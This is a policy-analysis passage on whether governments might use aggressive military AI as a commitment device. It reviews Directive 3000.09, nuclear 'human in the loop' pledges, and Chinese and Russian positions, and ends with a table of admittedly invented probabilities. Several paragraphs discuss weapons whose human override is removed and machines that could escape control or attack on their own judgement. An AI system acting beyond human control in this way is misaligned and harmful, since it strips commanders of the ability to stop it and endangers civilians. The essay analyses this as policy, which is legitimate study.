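American policy on autonomous weapons also assumes that people will stay in charge. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. It also calls for clear procedures by which trained operators can switch functions on and off. A weapon that follows these rules is a weak commitment device because people can still override it.

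The directive is departmental policy, however, and a secretary can change it without asking Congress. Hegseth's memo did not mention the directive, but it ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. The board that can waive non-statutory requirements might also be able to relax parts of the directive. The 2023 directive is therefore better evidence of what American officials have traditionally wanted than of what will bind them in a crisis.

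Pledges about nuclear weapons are worded more firmly. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That year the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

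None of these promises provides for inspection, and the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A government could keep to it while an AI interpreted the radar data and recommended a launch. The administration behind the American review and the Lima statement left office in January 2025, and a successor can replace a policy review. The January 2026 memo neither repeats nor withdraws them. Congress made the principle somewhat more permanent in December 2024, when it added a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, to the annual defence act. Under that provision, AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

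These pledges count against the prediction that states will delegate to hawkish machines, at least for nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to benefit from an automated nuclear threat would have a reason to refuse such a pledge or publicly renounce it. A government that secretly broke the pledge would risk an accident without intimidating its rivals.

### China and Russia

Far less is known about what China and Russia ask of their military AI. No court has published their officials' emails with suppliers. Most of the available evidence is diplomatic papers, speeches and articles by military theorists, any of which may be propaganda or only one officer's opinion.

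China has told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that some of these weapons are unacceptable. In a 2022 paper it described these as lethal weapons that work without any human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and may evolve beyond what their makers expect. A weapon might have to meet every part of this description to count as unacceptable, in which case adding an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable. Still, the description includes the lack of an override, which is the feature a commitment device most needs, among the things to prohibit.

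Chinese military theorists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up command and takes over some of it. They also worry that the systems will prove unreliable or escape control. The party leader has a further reason to distrust them, because a machine he could not recall would weaken his sole authority over nuclear launches. This suggests that China wants fast systems that stay under control, although the evidence would look much the same if its private plans were different.

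Russia has done more to keep its options open. It argues that existing international law is sufficient, and it voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. When Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement, Russia had made no similar pledge. Opposing restrictions is weak evidence of hawkish delegation, because a government may simply want to avoid falling behind.

The Soviet government kept Dead Hand secret, which limited its value as a deterrent, but in 2018 Russia's president publicly announced an unmanned, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. That announcement comes closer to frightening rivals with a machine than anything in the American record, but he advertised the vehicle's range and destructive power and did not suggest that it would decide for itself when to attack.

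### What would count as evidence

A government that only wants obedience would also demand fewer refusals or looser contracts, so such demands cannot show that a government wants a hawkish delegate. Actions that make sense only or mainly for their effect on rivals would be better evidence.

A government that wanted to use AI as a commitment device might, for example, publicly display its model's aggressiveness. It could release tests in which the model chose war more readily than its own officers did, let a rival's experts test the model in crises of their choosing, or publish a contract specifying how little weight the model should give to the country's losses. These measures would not help in battle, so a general who only wanted to win would have no reason to ask for them.

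Another sign of strategic delegation would be a government removing the override from a decision that people had time to make. A missile defence system that acts within seconds may have no override because nobody could use one in time, and a drone may lose contact with its operator because of jamming. Neither reason would explain why a government had locked itself out of a machine that controlled a blockade for several weeks. The evidence would be stronger still if the government announced that it had done this, and if it stopped updating the model so that rivals could count on the model's disposition staying the same.

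The next table shows how much each observation should change an analyst's estimate of the chance that a government wants a hawkish delegate, starting from 5%. The percentages are invented, and the last row assumes that the two kinds of conduct occur independently.

| What the government does | How often, if it wants a hawkish delegate | How often, if it does not | Chance that it wants one |
|---|---|---|---|
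| Demands fewer refusals and looser contracts | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Removes the override | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| Displays the machine's aggressiveness | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| Removes the override and displays the aggressiveness | 20% | 0.2% | 84% |

The American record of 2026 belongs in the first row. To see whether that has changed, analysts could watch for revisions to Directive 3000.09 that drop the procedures for switching a weapon off, for any government that withdraws its nuclear pledge, and for what officials choose to reveal about Project Grant. A demonstration for foreign military attachés, meant mainly to show the machine's readiness to fight, would be stronger evidence than any of these.
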